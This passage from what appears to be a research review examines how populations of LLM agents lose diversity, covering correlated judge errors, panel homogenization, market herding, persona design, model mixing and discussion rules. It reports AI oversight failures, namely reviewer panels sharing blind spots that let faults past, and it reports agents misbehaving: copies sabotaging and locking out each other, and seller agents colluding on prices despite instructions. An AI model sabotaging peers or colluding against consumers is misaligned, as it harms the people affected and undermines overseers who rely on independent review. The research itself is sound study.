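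Measured correlations are nearly as high even when the reviewers run on different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not have raised that number above about 2.6. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that the majority verdict of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

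All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Given their individual error rates, all nine would be wrong on about one item in 25,000 if their errors were independent, and on about one in three if they were perfect copies. The actual rate, about one in 20, is proportionally closer to the rate for copies. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9% of the time.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with people. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. If a sentence has two fair readings and nine models prefer the less popular one, all nine count as wrong. Such disagreements can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number was also about 2 on a task where the judges compared pairs of answers.

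Other panels give similar figures. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations that checked product descriptions for online shops counted as about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those correlations, a panel of any size could count as at most 1.9 independent votes if its judges shared a family, or 2.9 if they all came from different families. A single-model panel therefore understates what a mixed panel could do, but only by about one independent vote. The *SynthAVE* panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even if it counts as only a few independent votes.

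*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. Errors from two of the judges, which differed only in the random seed used in training, had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

The effective number describes the accuracy of an average. It doesn't give the chance that every reviewer misses the same fault, which a safety test also needs. The only sure way to measure that chance is to plant known faults and count how many get past the whole panel.

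### Review panels that talk

So far the reviewers have judged separately. When they also read each other's opinions, they become more alike with every round.

Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured this in panels where each agent gives a score, reads the others' comments and scores again, for five rounds. They tracked three changes. *Conformity* means the variance of the agents' scores falls. *Polarization* here means their average score moves closer to either end of the scale, not that the agents split into two camps. *Inertia* means the average changes less from one round to the next.

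Suppose four reviewers score a program in three rounds on a scale from 1 to 5. They give it 2, 3, 3 and 4, then 3, 4, 4 and 4, and then all 4s. The variance of their scores falls from 0.5 to 0.19 to 0. The average rises from 3 to 3.75 to 4, closer to the top of the scale, and the increase between rounds shrinks from 0.75 to 0.25.

The same three patterns would also appear if the program had improved and the reviewers had noticed, so they do not prove on their own that anything went wrong. Ganesh and colleagues found all three in every application they tested. The variance typically fell by half or more, and the last change in the average was less than about a fifth of the first. The evidence of harm comes from what happened in each application.

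In *code review*, one agent wrote programs for 280 tasks that invite security flaws. Four others reviewed the programs for security, correctness, efficiency and readability, and the writer revised them. The share of programs with flaws fell by up to half. But among the programs that reviewers rated fit for use, some kinds of flaw, such as failing to check where a web link leads, became more common from round to round. The writer kept adding these flaws while the reviewers grew more confident. Several of the same blind spots appeared with different models, so companies that never share code could end up with the same weakness.

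In *hiring*, four agents scored 8,000 synthetic résumés. Within each set of 40, the résumés differed only in hints about the applicant's gender and ethnicity. Ganesh and colleagues secretly instructed one agent to favor applicants according to stereotypes about the job, then removed the instruction after two rounds. By then the other agents' scores had shifted in the same direction, and the bias remained until the end. In a test on one model, early interference did more lasting damage than the same interference later. Replacing a faulty agent may therefore not undo the damage once the others have read its opinions.

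In *peer review*, three reviewer agents scored 1,950 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, while another agent summarized the discussion and a fifth answered as the paper's author. The gap between research areas' average scores widened over the rounds, and the same areas did worse with every model. Some of the gap could reflect real differences in quality, since there was no independent measure of it. But a paper's quality does not change between rounds, so the widening must come from the discussion or from repeated scoring.

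Ganesh and colleagues did not run agents alone for comparison, so some of the change may have come from repeated scoring rather than from reading the other agents. This problem affects the hiring result least, because the bias came from a known instruction and spread to agents that never received it. Panels that mixed models showed the same harms in all three applications.

A group can also fail when its members start with different information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. All four agents knew facts that favored the worse option, and each also had facts that only it knew, which favored the better one. With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. With Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, groups chose correctly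 in about 85% of cases.

These agents had something different to contribute, but the discussion settled on what they all knew. Human groups make the same mistake, so the result alone does not show that LLM agents are worse. Huang and colleagues saw a related failure in which a majority overruled better-informed agents, even though the moderator initially opposed the majority's view.

### When the shared belief is wrong

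The formula for reviewers applies to any system that adds up many agents' actions. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use it for traders, whose combined orders move a price. They divide each order into a part that pushes the price toward the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average over N traders is

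(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as traders are added, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues tested seven models on 64 market situations and found a floor of 0.010, about half the variance of a single model (0.021). More capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. That finding rests on 21 pairs of only seven models, so a few unusual models could strongly affect it.

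In a simulated market, agents that behaved alike did no harm at first. All the agents received an accurate estimate of the traded asset's true value, which jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As LLM agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely, because the LLM agents agreed on an estimate that was correct.

Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to every agent's prompt in every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of LLM agents, the average gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times its baseline. With neutral comments, every order pushed the price in the right direction. With the false comments, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

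This shows that a population can be stable in one test and unstable in another when only the shared information changes. A safety test in which every agent has correct information may therefore make a uniform population look much safer than it is. It is unclear how much of the damage came from the models' similarity, because every agent read the same false comments telling it to trade on the lower figure, and a mixed population might have followed them too. An experimenter could separate the causes by giving the comments to only some of the agents, or by giving the same comments to a mixed population.

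### Failures that copies also show

Copies of one model don't always act alike, and a test that uses only one model can reveal conflicts between them if they have different tasks. Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and the copies began to sabotage each other's work.

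How the conflicts ended depended on the model. Nearly all runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, ended with one agent forcing the others out or were never settled. More capable models were not reliably more peaceful. Some of their runs reached a truce only after one agent had locked the others out.

Copies can also divide up work if they can communicate. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw. When they ran on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws. Separate agents with assigned search areas had found only 12 of these, but the group was free to search more widely and used about four times as much computation. In the areas both approaches covered, the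 cost of finding flaws was comparable.

Agreement among copies can harm people outside the group. When Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product and gave them a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they matched each other's public prices to the penny. Equal prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, since sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price under full competition. The better measure is how far the price stays above cost, which Anthropic does not report. Huang and colleagues also found that sellers gradually began keeping prices high without an explicit agreement, and warnings in the instructions often failed to stop them.

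Copies of a model find a common price the same way they find a common number or city, so a single-model test may overstate how easily sellers on different models would collude. Such a test could also understate the risk of prolonged conflict. A truce requires every agent to agree, and three copies of a model that seeks one will probably all do so. If one of the three ran on a model that usually fights to the end, they might never reach a truce, but Anthropic's experiment did not include mixed groups.

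## Can better persona descriptions restore diversity?

Better persona descriptions can restore part of the missing diversity, mainly in the traits they describe. Adding more personas of the same kind does little. Long interviews and carefully worded instructions widen the spread of agents' answers or choices, but agents with similar descriptions often remain too alike. A trait that shows up in agents' questionnaire answers may have little effect when they talk or play a game.

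### More personas

Running more agents, the simplest remedy, did little to restore diversity when Xiao and colleagues tested it. They drew between 50 and 1,100 of their personas, five times at each size, and repeated their measurements on the personality test. As the samples grew, those of humans quickly covered most of the human range, but those of agents gained little coverage and few extra dimensions of variation, and they moved further from a natural, random scatter.

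Xiao and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes from the model, not the sample size. A kind of person that appears once in 10,000 agents would be missing from 90% of populations of 1,100, so their test cannot distinguish it from a kind that never appears. However, few simulations are large enough for this difference to matter.

### Demographic personas

In their naming experiment, Ballestero and colleagues also gave 14 models personas based on the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 of their human participants. Agents with different personas matched less often than plain copies of a model, whichever reward they faced. This brought them closer to people, but when the task rewarded differing, they still matched significantly more often than people did.

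The new prompts also described the partner as a person instead of another language model. In a separate test, that change alone raised agreement by only about one percentage point, so the personas probably account for nearly all of the drop.

The benefit disappeared when Ballestero and colleagues looked at all pairs, most of which combine two different models. Personas did not help these pairs differ, and made the pairs worse at matching. Even without personas, two different models rarely chose the same answer when the task rewarded differing, so personas had much less similarity to remove.

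### Personas that set a behavior

A persona can also describe the behavior that the researcher wants to vary. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, using a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Players choose among nine locations. Location x gives x² points, but a predator attacks more often at higher-numbered locations, and a player who is attacked loses 10 points. Players must learn the chances of an attack from experience. They play 120 rounds alone, then 60 with a partner, in which the pair goes to the midpoint of its two choices.

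To measure each player's attitude to risk, the researchers fitted the value that the player seems to place on a location:

Q(x) = V(x) · (x²)^θ − (1 − V(x)) · 10^θ.

Here V(x) is the player's current estimate of the chance of being safe at x. The player is cautious when θ is below 1 and bold when it is above 1. Agents on Llama 3.3 70B without personas had an average θ of 0.65, close to the human average of 0.74, but their standard deviation was only 0.19, compared with 0.33 among people.

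Okada and colleagues wrote eight short personas about risk and tested each on 50 agents. With the two most cautious personas, every agent chose location 1 in every round. The other six produced average θ values of 0.33, 0.57, 0.70, 1.40, 1.43 and 1.46. No persona produced an average between 0.70 and 1.40, but a person one standard deviation bolder than the human average would fall in that gap, with a θ of about 1.07. The risk personas in the AI race had similarly abrupt effects.

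The plain meaning of a persona description was a poor predictor of how agents behaved. The persona that produced a θ of 0.33 said that the best choice has the highest average payoff and that the agent weighs gains and losses evenly. That describes a risk-neutral agent, with a θ of 1, but the agents played so cautiously that the researchers used it as their "averse" persona.

The main experiment used three of the texts and 800 agents, half of them bold. When the agents played alone, the standard deviation of their average locations was 1.89, compared with 0.70 without personas and 1.36 among people. The researchers chose this mix to create pairs with different attitudes, not to match the human spread, and another mix could have matched it. But about 88% of the variance came from which of the three texts an agent had received, so even a better mix would still consist of three groups of similar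 agents.

Agent pairs resembled human pairs more in their results than in how the partners moved. Partners moved toward each other in both populations, but the bolder partner moved further among people (0.54 locations, compared with 0.34 for the cautious one), while the cautious partner moved further among agents (0.67, compared with 0.36). From round to round, people moved more when they were far from their partner, and they responded to their partner's last move. Agents reacted to distance about a fifth as strongly and showed no detectable response to the last move.

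After each paired round, players divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partner on a five-level scale. The typical person used four levels, while the typical agent used about two. Agents chose an equal split 74% of the time. So the personas gave agents different attitudes to risk, but the agents still judged responsibility in rather similar ways.

### Generated personas

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) try to cover the whole range of possible people, including rare ones, rather than match how common each type of person is. They argue that rare users often cause the failures that a stress test should find. Their method searches for a program that can write a varied set of personas for any setting.

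The program receives a description of the setting, such as customers of a food delivery app, and usually two or three traits that should vary. A language model first writes a short sketch of each person, including where that person falls on each trait. It then expands every sketch into a full persona.

Paglieri and colleagues improved the program with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code. Each of the 500 rounds had four steps:

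1. Gemini 2.5 Pro changes the program.
2. The new program writes 25 personas for each of several questionnaires.
3. Gemma 3 27B plays the personas and answers the questions, which gives each persona a score on every trait.
4. Six measures rate how widely and evenly the scores are spread, and AlphaEvolve keeps the best programs on each measure for further changes.

Most of the best programs first picked evenly spread points along the traits and then had the language model describe someone at each point, rather than letting the model choose the people. One of the three programs the search started from already did this. The best programs also replaced childhood memories with beliefs, everyday rules for making decisions, and examples of how the person behaves.

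The researchers then compared 100 personas per method with 1,000 people on a personality test that the search had never used. The evolved program's personas covered 62.9% of the human range, and 98% of them gave results within it. A fresh sample of people covered 91.1%, personas based on US demographic statistics covered 51.5%, and agents given only a name covered 28.1%. A single rewrite of the starting program by Claude Opus 4.6 reached 54.1%, so the long search added about nine points.

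This is a clear improvement, but the test averages each persona's answers by trait. Two agents with the same five averages count as identical even if their individual answers differ, and a population could score well even if each agent gives the same answer to every question about a trait. The 62.9% is therefore not comparable to Xiao and colleagues' coverage, which used all 44 answers.

Some of the variety carried over to open-ended tasks. After a simulated crash in which a distracted driver badly damaged their car, personas from the simpler methods stayed polite, while some of the evolved personas became openly frustrated. In another test, personas reacted to a plan for moving to London. The evolved personas raised 78.9% of all the problems found by any method, compared with 53.5% for personas based on US demographics. The problems included visa dates that clashed with school enrollment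 and deposits due before the first salary. The total excludes any problems that every method missed.

The search took three days and about 25 million calls to Gemma, but the finished program takes little compute to use. It also worked with two other models. Its populations contain far more unusual people than a real town does, so Paglieri and colleagues suggest drawing a more typical sample from them afterward. In a simulated society, the researcher would have to do this before the agents interact, because the mix affects what every agent experiences. The tests did not include interaction between agents or choices with payoffs.

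### Interviews and long survey records

Interviews cost more because they require real people. The best-known interview study is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024). An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, producing transcripts of about 6,500 words each. In the original result, agents based on these interviews scored 85% relative to the participants' own consistency, which is the figure Anthis and colleagues cite. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), agents with only demographic information reached about 70% on the same scale.

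The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and includes a baseline showing how much of such a score requires knowing anything about the person.

| Information about the person | Correct answers | As a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None (the most common answer every time) | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 75% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
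| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A program that gives everyone the most common answer would therefore score 75% on the scale used for the original result. Demographics added almost nothing to that score. The interview closed half of the gap between that score and people's consistency with their own answers, and the interview and survey together closed two-thirds.

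Rich personas also restored some variety. Personas that combined interviews and surveys closed 57% of the gap in spread between demographic agents and people. For example, if demographic agents had 60% of the human spread, agents with the combined personas would have about 83%. The agents' tendency to sort attitudes too neatly by ideology shrank by a similar proportion.

These rich personas brought no such gain in the economic games, which included a public goods game and a Prisoner's Dilemma. The average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 for people who played again. The agents still played more like earnings maximizers than the participants did. Games like these are the kind of task where a safety test most needs free riders and conditional cooperators.

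Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, report a less favorable result for survey records. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it, then measured how much of the variance in the deviations the agents explained. Across 18 studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with a full record of earlier surveys. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

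Random changes of mind explain only part of this failure. In a related dataset, where people answered the same questions twice, 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable. Of those percentage points, 6.4 came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers. The other 54.8 were specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people but cilantro less. The agents captured about a tenth of this part, while people's own earlier answers captured 58%.

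Park and colleagues may have obtained better results because their personas related more closely to the questions. Their agents had answers to other questions from the same survey, although the researchers removed close overlaps. In Ahn and colleagues' study, the question-specific differences that the agents captured accounted for 13.4% of the variance on questions about policy support, but only 0.4% on questions outside that task. A long biography may therefore add little diversity if it contains nothing relevant to the simulated situation.

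GPT-4.1 also leaves some relevant information unused. A simple regression on the same records explained 9.00% of the variance in the 18 studies, about twice as much as GPT-4.1, although the regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions. Richer descriptions can also introduce bias. Columbia University's DAPLab, whose researchers ran the studies, reports that they moved the simulated results in a progressive direction.

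### Training models to play personas

Developers can train a model for role-play instead of relying on the prompt, but Xiao and colleagues found that this can narrow the population. Coverage of the human range was 0.64 for Qwen3-32B, 0.56 after fine-tuning on examples of role-play, and 0.38 after a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. After reinforcement learning, the agents varied in more independent ways, but many of the new combinations were unlike those of the people in the sample.

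Xiao and colleagues trained the middle model themselves to approximate a stage in the last model's development, so the division between the stages is inexact. Fine-tuning also narrowed the population that ran on Llama 3.1 8B. The training data for that model came from literary characters, who may not answer a personality test the way ordinary people do.

Training on people's answers gives better but mixed results. In the 18 studies that Ahn and colleagues analyzed, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers raised the typical spread from 63% to 93% of the human level. But the model's answers did not match the participants better, as the share of variance it explained through question-specific differences fell from 4.31% to 1.71%.

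That matters even if nobody needs a copy of a particular person, because a behavioral type shows only across many choices by the same agent. If training varies the answers without connecting them to the persona, the answers to every question can have a realistic spread while the population still lacks realistic types.

Park and colleagues improved accuracy and variety by training Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, and the model closed a median of 69.3% of the gap on eight kinds of distortion, compared with 53.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 without such training. The training did not make play in the economic games more human. Because the method needs human answers to the same questions, it can extend a survey to more people but is harder to use for a situation nobody has faced yet.

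### Following a persona without caricaturing it

In Xiao and colleagues' personality test, the agents that followed their personas most closely exaggerated them, but following the persona less closely did not make a population more human-like. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B nearly halved the gap between agents with high and low levels of a trait, but it also reduced coverage and lowered the correlation between assigned and measured traits from 0.92 to 0.80. MiniMax-M2-Her had the smallest gap, but it also had the lowest coverage and a correlation of only 0.41.

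The exaggeration comes mostly from a lack of variety among agents with the same trait level, so personas with finer gradations might reduce it. One way to create them is to use evenly spread points, as Persona Generators does. But in the foraging experiment, small steps in the wording produced large jumps in behavior, which is a reason for caution.

### Whether stated traits carry over to behavior

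An agent can also state a distinctive opinion and then fail to act on it. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) tested this with demographic personas and nine topics, from taxes to Coca-Cola versus Pepsi. Each agent first rated a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and answered nine questions about how easily others could change its mind. The researchers then paired agents for a conversation, and another model rated how much they agreed at the end, also from 1 to 5.

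Pairs with similar opinions agreed more. But pairs with opposite opinions, where one agent had chosen 1 and the other 5, still averaged between 3.5 and 3.7. Fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3. The agents disagreed only weakly even when the researchers gave them political identities meant to make them take sides.

Mooney and colleagues estimate that opposite pairs should have averaged 1.8. They assume opponents disagree as strongly as like-minded agents agree, but no human conversations support this. People are often polite to someone they disagree with, so the true shortfall may be smaller.

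Two other results are harder to explain by politeness. Agents who both strongly rejected a statement agreed much less than agents who both strongly supported it, and about as much as pairs in which one agent had chosen 2 and the other 5. This could partly be a judging error, since the judge may have mistaken shared criticism of a topic for disagreement between the speakers. Willingness to change one's mind also had little effect among pairs with opposite opinions, where it should have mattered most. Only 6 of 28 combinations of openness produced more agreement in these pairs than two stubborn agents did.

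All seven models that Mooney and colleagues tested showed the expected broad trends, but none passed the tests for balanced disagreement and equal treatment of shared likes and dislikes. Those models are small and old, but newer models also gave mixed results in the discussions about electric car subsidies, so whether a stated opinion stays the same during a conversation depends on the model as well as the persona.

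## Do mixed models, sampling changes or discussion rules restore diversity?

Each remedy restores some diversity, but none has produced a population that varies the way people do. Mixing models makes agents less alike only to the extent that the models differ. Sampling changes make answers more varied without giving agents stable differences. Discussion rules delay the loss of disagreement, usually by about one round, although one rule greatly reduced the number of groups in which every agent ended on the same side.

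### How much mixing models can add

Suppose M models each run an equal share of a large population. Two randomly chosen agents then share a model with probability 1/M. If copies of one model agree at a rate s and different models agree at a rate c, the agreement rate of the whole population is

A = s / M + (1 − 1/M) c.

In the naming experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, when nothing depended on the answer, two agents running the same model agreed 58% of the time (s) and two running different models agreed 36% of the time (c). Adding more models with the same average similarity could therefore never bring a population's agreement rate below 36%, while people agreed only 14% of the time. An even mix of two models would lower the rate to 47%, half of the possible reduction, and four models would lower it to about 42%, three-quarters of the possible reduction. Mixing came closer to the human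 rate when the task rewarded different answers, where the limit was 8%, compared with 4% for people.

The limit exists because different models often give the same answers. When Ballestero and colleagues asked for a professional athlete, 68% of all the models' answers were LeBron James. The most common human answer, Michael Jordan, made up only 25% of human answers. If one answer makes up 68% of a pool, two randomly chosen answers will match at least 46% of the time (0.68²), however many models contributed to the pool.

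Pairs of models that often gave the same answer without a reward also tended to do so when the task rewarded different answers. A researcher could therefore use a quick naming test to find models that are likely to behave differently.

### Shared blind spots

Jiang and colleagues argue in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Their main example is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time"; they report that the models' answers to it fall into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these answers in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) and found no such pattern.

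Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, but two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe, even if different people wrote them. Some similarity remained after Schaeffer and colleagues accounted for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. The naming experiment avoids this problem because people answered the same questions as the models.

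Models also make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), cited by Fadel and colleagues, covered more than 350 models and found that pairs of models gave the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict, especially among the more accurate models. A panel of the best models from several companies may therefore be less varied than it appears. The title of Goel and colleagues' 2025 paper on such errors states the safety concern: *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*.

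In the example of five reviewers that each miss 10% of the faults, copies with identical mistakes let the full 10% through. If five different models all miss the same 4% and their other misses are independent, just over 4% get through. Mixing models then removes more than half of the undetected faults, but adding more models that also miss the same 4% would remove almost none of the rest.

Testing a mixed population can reveal exploitation that a single-model test misses, because the payoff gaps in mixed groups come from habits that differ between models. Neither kind of test will reveal a weakness that every model shares.

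### Tests of mixed panels

Ganesh and colleagues mixed the models in the panels they had used for code review, hiring and peer review. In code review, one model wrote the programs and another reviewed them, in all six pairings of three models. In peer review, the author, the reviewers and the agent that summarized the discussion ran on different models. In both experiments, the reviewers on a panel apparently shared one model, whereas in hiring each of the four evaluators ran on a different one.

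The harms persisted in all three cases. Some security flaws became more common in approved programs, and the gap between research areas widened. In hiring, the researchers gave the biased instruction to each evaluator in turn, and the bias still spread to the others.

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that models from different families have the same blind spots. Shared blind spots explain the security flaws better than the hiring result, where the other evaluators adopted the bias during the discussion even though they ran on different models.

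*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* reports partial success with varied agents. Its theory predicts that small individual biases turn into a biased group decision fairly abruptly once conditions pass a critical point. In the experiments, differences between the agents made this change more gradual and suppressed the biased consensus. Such differences should help most when the agents' biases point in different directions. If all the models lean the same way, mixing them does not offset their shared bias.

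### Temperature and random seeds

Ballestero and colleagues repeated their naming experiment with ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures that each allowed. At the highest temperatures, copies of the same model agreed less often in every version of the task. This improved their results when the task rewarded different answers and worsened them when it rewarded matching. People still did better than the models at giving different answers and worse at matching. The researchers excluded three other models because extreme temperatures made their output unintelligible.

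Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two words to the power 1/T, so it can weaken a model's preference but never reverse it. Suppose a model cooperates 99% of the time, and a researcher wants it to defect 30% of the time. The odds of cooperating must fall from 99:1 to 7:3, which takes a temperature of about 5.4. If the agents also reason and write messages at that temperature, the text will probably be gibberish.

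Even then, the population would lack free riders. If every agent defects in a random 30% of rounds, the chance that a particular agent defects ten times in a row is about 6 in a million.

Varied wording can also be misleading in conversation. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents talk freely for 200 rounds at temperatures from 0 to 2. They converted each block of ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measured how far the conversation moved from its first block.

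Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the number of different words about 36-fold with Microsoft's Phi-4 and 21-fold with OpenAI's GPT-4-mini. But the average embedding distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02 with Phi-4 and from 0.11 to 0.03 with GPT-4-mini. Much of the text at a temperature of 2 was jumbled word fragments in several languages. Such fragments may have similar embeddings, which could explain part of the fall. Moderate temperatures usually produced the widest range of meaning.

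A new random seed does even less to restore diversity than a higher temperature. It changes which answer a model samples, but not the probability of each answer. Ganesh and colleagues ran each panel ten times with different seeds. The panels' scores and programs varied from run to run, but the same harms kept appearing.

### Asking for a list of answers

Changing the request can help more than changing the randomness. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, copies of the same model agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% when they simply tried to differ. Different models that used lists matched only 3% of the time, slightly less often than people did, so combining lists with mixed models removed the whole shortfall in diversity on this task.

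The copies still did not choose evenly. If they had, two copies would have matched only 1% of the time with a list of 100 answers and 8% with the 12 months. A program outside the model could choose at random instead. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes another approach, String Seed of Thought, which uses random strings as the source of randomness.

The list also helped when only one of two copies used it. The pair then matched 4% of the time, the same rate as people, partly because the copies were following different procedures.

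In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose, the user asks the model for a list of responses with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The model might assign 0.35 to one joke and 0.25 to another, and a program then draws one according to these probabilities. Even if post-training has pushed the model toward one typical joke, a typical list of five still contains several different jokes. In Zhang and colleagues' test on Tulu 3, this kind of prompt restored a little over half of the diversity that post-training had removed.

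The stated probabilities may contribute little to this gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain instruction to generate all the answers. After 50 answers to a set of simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 90% with the plain instruction, 84% with a version that added probabilities, and 69% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For Llama 8B, coverage was 89%, 90% and 79%, respectively.

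Smaller changes to the prompt can also reduce agreement. When Ballestero and colleagues added an instruction to "think thoroughly" to the version of their task without a reward, agreement fell from 57% to 45% between copies and from 35% to 26% across all pairs of models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raises measured diversity. They therefore reject Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that remedies applied when the model is used are inadequate and that developers must change the training.

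All of these tests give higher scores for more varied answers. That suits brainstorming or a search for unusual failures, but a simulated public should give each answer about as often as real people do. People in the naming experiment also had favorites, so drawing evenly from a long list would make a simulated public more varied than the real one. The probabilities a model states for each answer could correct this only if they matched how often people give that answer, which models still estimate imperfectly.

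A list also adds variety to individual answers without making the agents consistently different from one another. To create stable types, a researcher would have to draw one strategy for each agent at the start and keep it throughout the simulation. That strategy would then work as a persona, which the agent might not follow.

### Three discussion rules

Fadel and colleagues tested three rules for preserving disagreement in their groups of 25 agents. They ran 108 discussions under each rule and compared them with the 108 ordinary discussions, which started from the same texts.

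*Private anchor* has each agent write two answers, a private one and a public one that its neighbors can read. The program then computes an anchor,

A = αy + (1 − α)q,

where y is the agent's private stance, q is its neighbors' average public stance, and α is a self-trust value between 0.75 and 0.95. For example, an agent with a private stance of −0.67 whose neighbors average +0.5 has an anchor of −0.38 when α is 0.75 and −0.61 when α is 0.95. Self-trust rises to its maximum when several neighbors have moved in the same direction, apparently just to follow the group.

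A judge model compares each new private answer with the anchor. If the agent has changed its position without giving a reason, the program leaves that change out of the anchor. The agent never sees the anchor, but its public prompt includes the self-trust value and an instruction to rely on its own view.

*Order-balanced debate* changes both what an agent reads and when its stance can change. The program removes names, merges nearly identical texts, and groups the rest by side. It adds a note that the number of arguments is not a reason to change position. If a side shrinks to 30% or less, the program shows that side's recent arguments again.

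The agent then answers twice, once with each side's arguments listed first. Its stance changes only if both answers move in the same direction, and it changes by the smaller of the two moves. For example, if one answer moves two steps toward "for" and the other moves one, the agent moves one step. An agent whose stance is not neutral and has not changed for two rounds must respond to an argument for the opposite side.

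*Role-grounded reasoning* is the simplest rule. Each agent first writes a sentence about the issue from the point of view of its role, such as nurse or accountant, and must use it in its reasoning. The prompt says that agreement with others does not count as a reason.

| | Ordinary discussion | Private anchor (public answers) | Order-balanced debate | Role-grounded reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
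| Runs with more variance than the matched ordinary run | – | 65 | 84 | 74 |
| Average variance, round 10 | 0.113 | 0.179 | 0.226 | 0.187 |
| Average round in which variance had halved | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Runs in which variance had halved by round 10 | 105 | 89 | 91 | 84 |
| Runs ending with one identical stance | 21 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Other runs ending on one side | 32 | 40 | 5 | 42 |

All three rules preserved some variance, but none prevented the decline. The average variance was 0.573 in the first round. Under every rule, it halved within ten rounds in most discussions, usually about one round later than in an ordinary discussion.

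Private anchor delayed the decline in variance only in what the agents wrote for others. The variance of their private answers halved after an average of 2.9 rounds, although these answers kept more variance than the ordinary discussions in 68 runs.

The variance figures overstate how well private anchor and role-grounded reasoning worked. Under these rules, far fewer runs ended with all agents taking an identical stance, but more ended with all agents on the same side with different strengths of opinion. The opposing view disappears in both outcomes, and their combined total fell only from 53 runs to 46 with private anchor and 47 with role-grounded reasoning.

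Role-grounded reasoning also made the agents sound more different from each other. A simple classifier could identify an agent's role from its text 74% of the time, up from 18% in ordinary discussions. But runs where the agents' writing became more distinct did not clearly keep more variance in opinion, so agents can write differently and still reach the same conclusion.

Order-balanced debate worked best, recovering about half of the variance that ordinary groups lose when their agents interact. Only five of its runs ended with all agents holding the same stance or on the same side.

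However, the rule kept opposing views in the group largely by making the group more moderate, so its groups did not consist of two firm camps. In runs that would otherwise have ended in complete agreement, the typical distance from neutral fell from 1.00 to 0.54.

Some of this effect may come directly from the program. If agents never changed their minds, a group would keep all its variance, and order-balanced debate blocks many changes of mind. It also pushes agents toward the opposite side when they don't change their minds. Fadel and colleagues did not test these mechanisms separately, so the result does not show that the agents responded to arguments more like people do.

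The 30% threshold was chosen using the same runs, and the model that scored the final stances also helped run the rule. With Qwen2.5 7B, order-balanced debate preserved less variance on average than role-grounded reasoning did.

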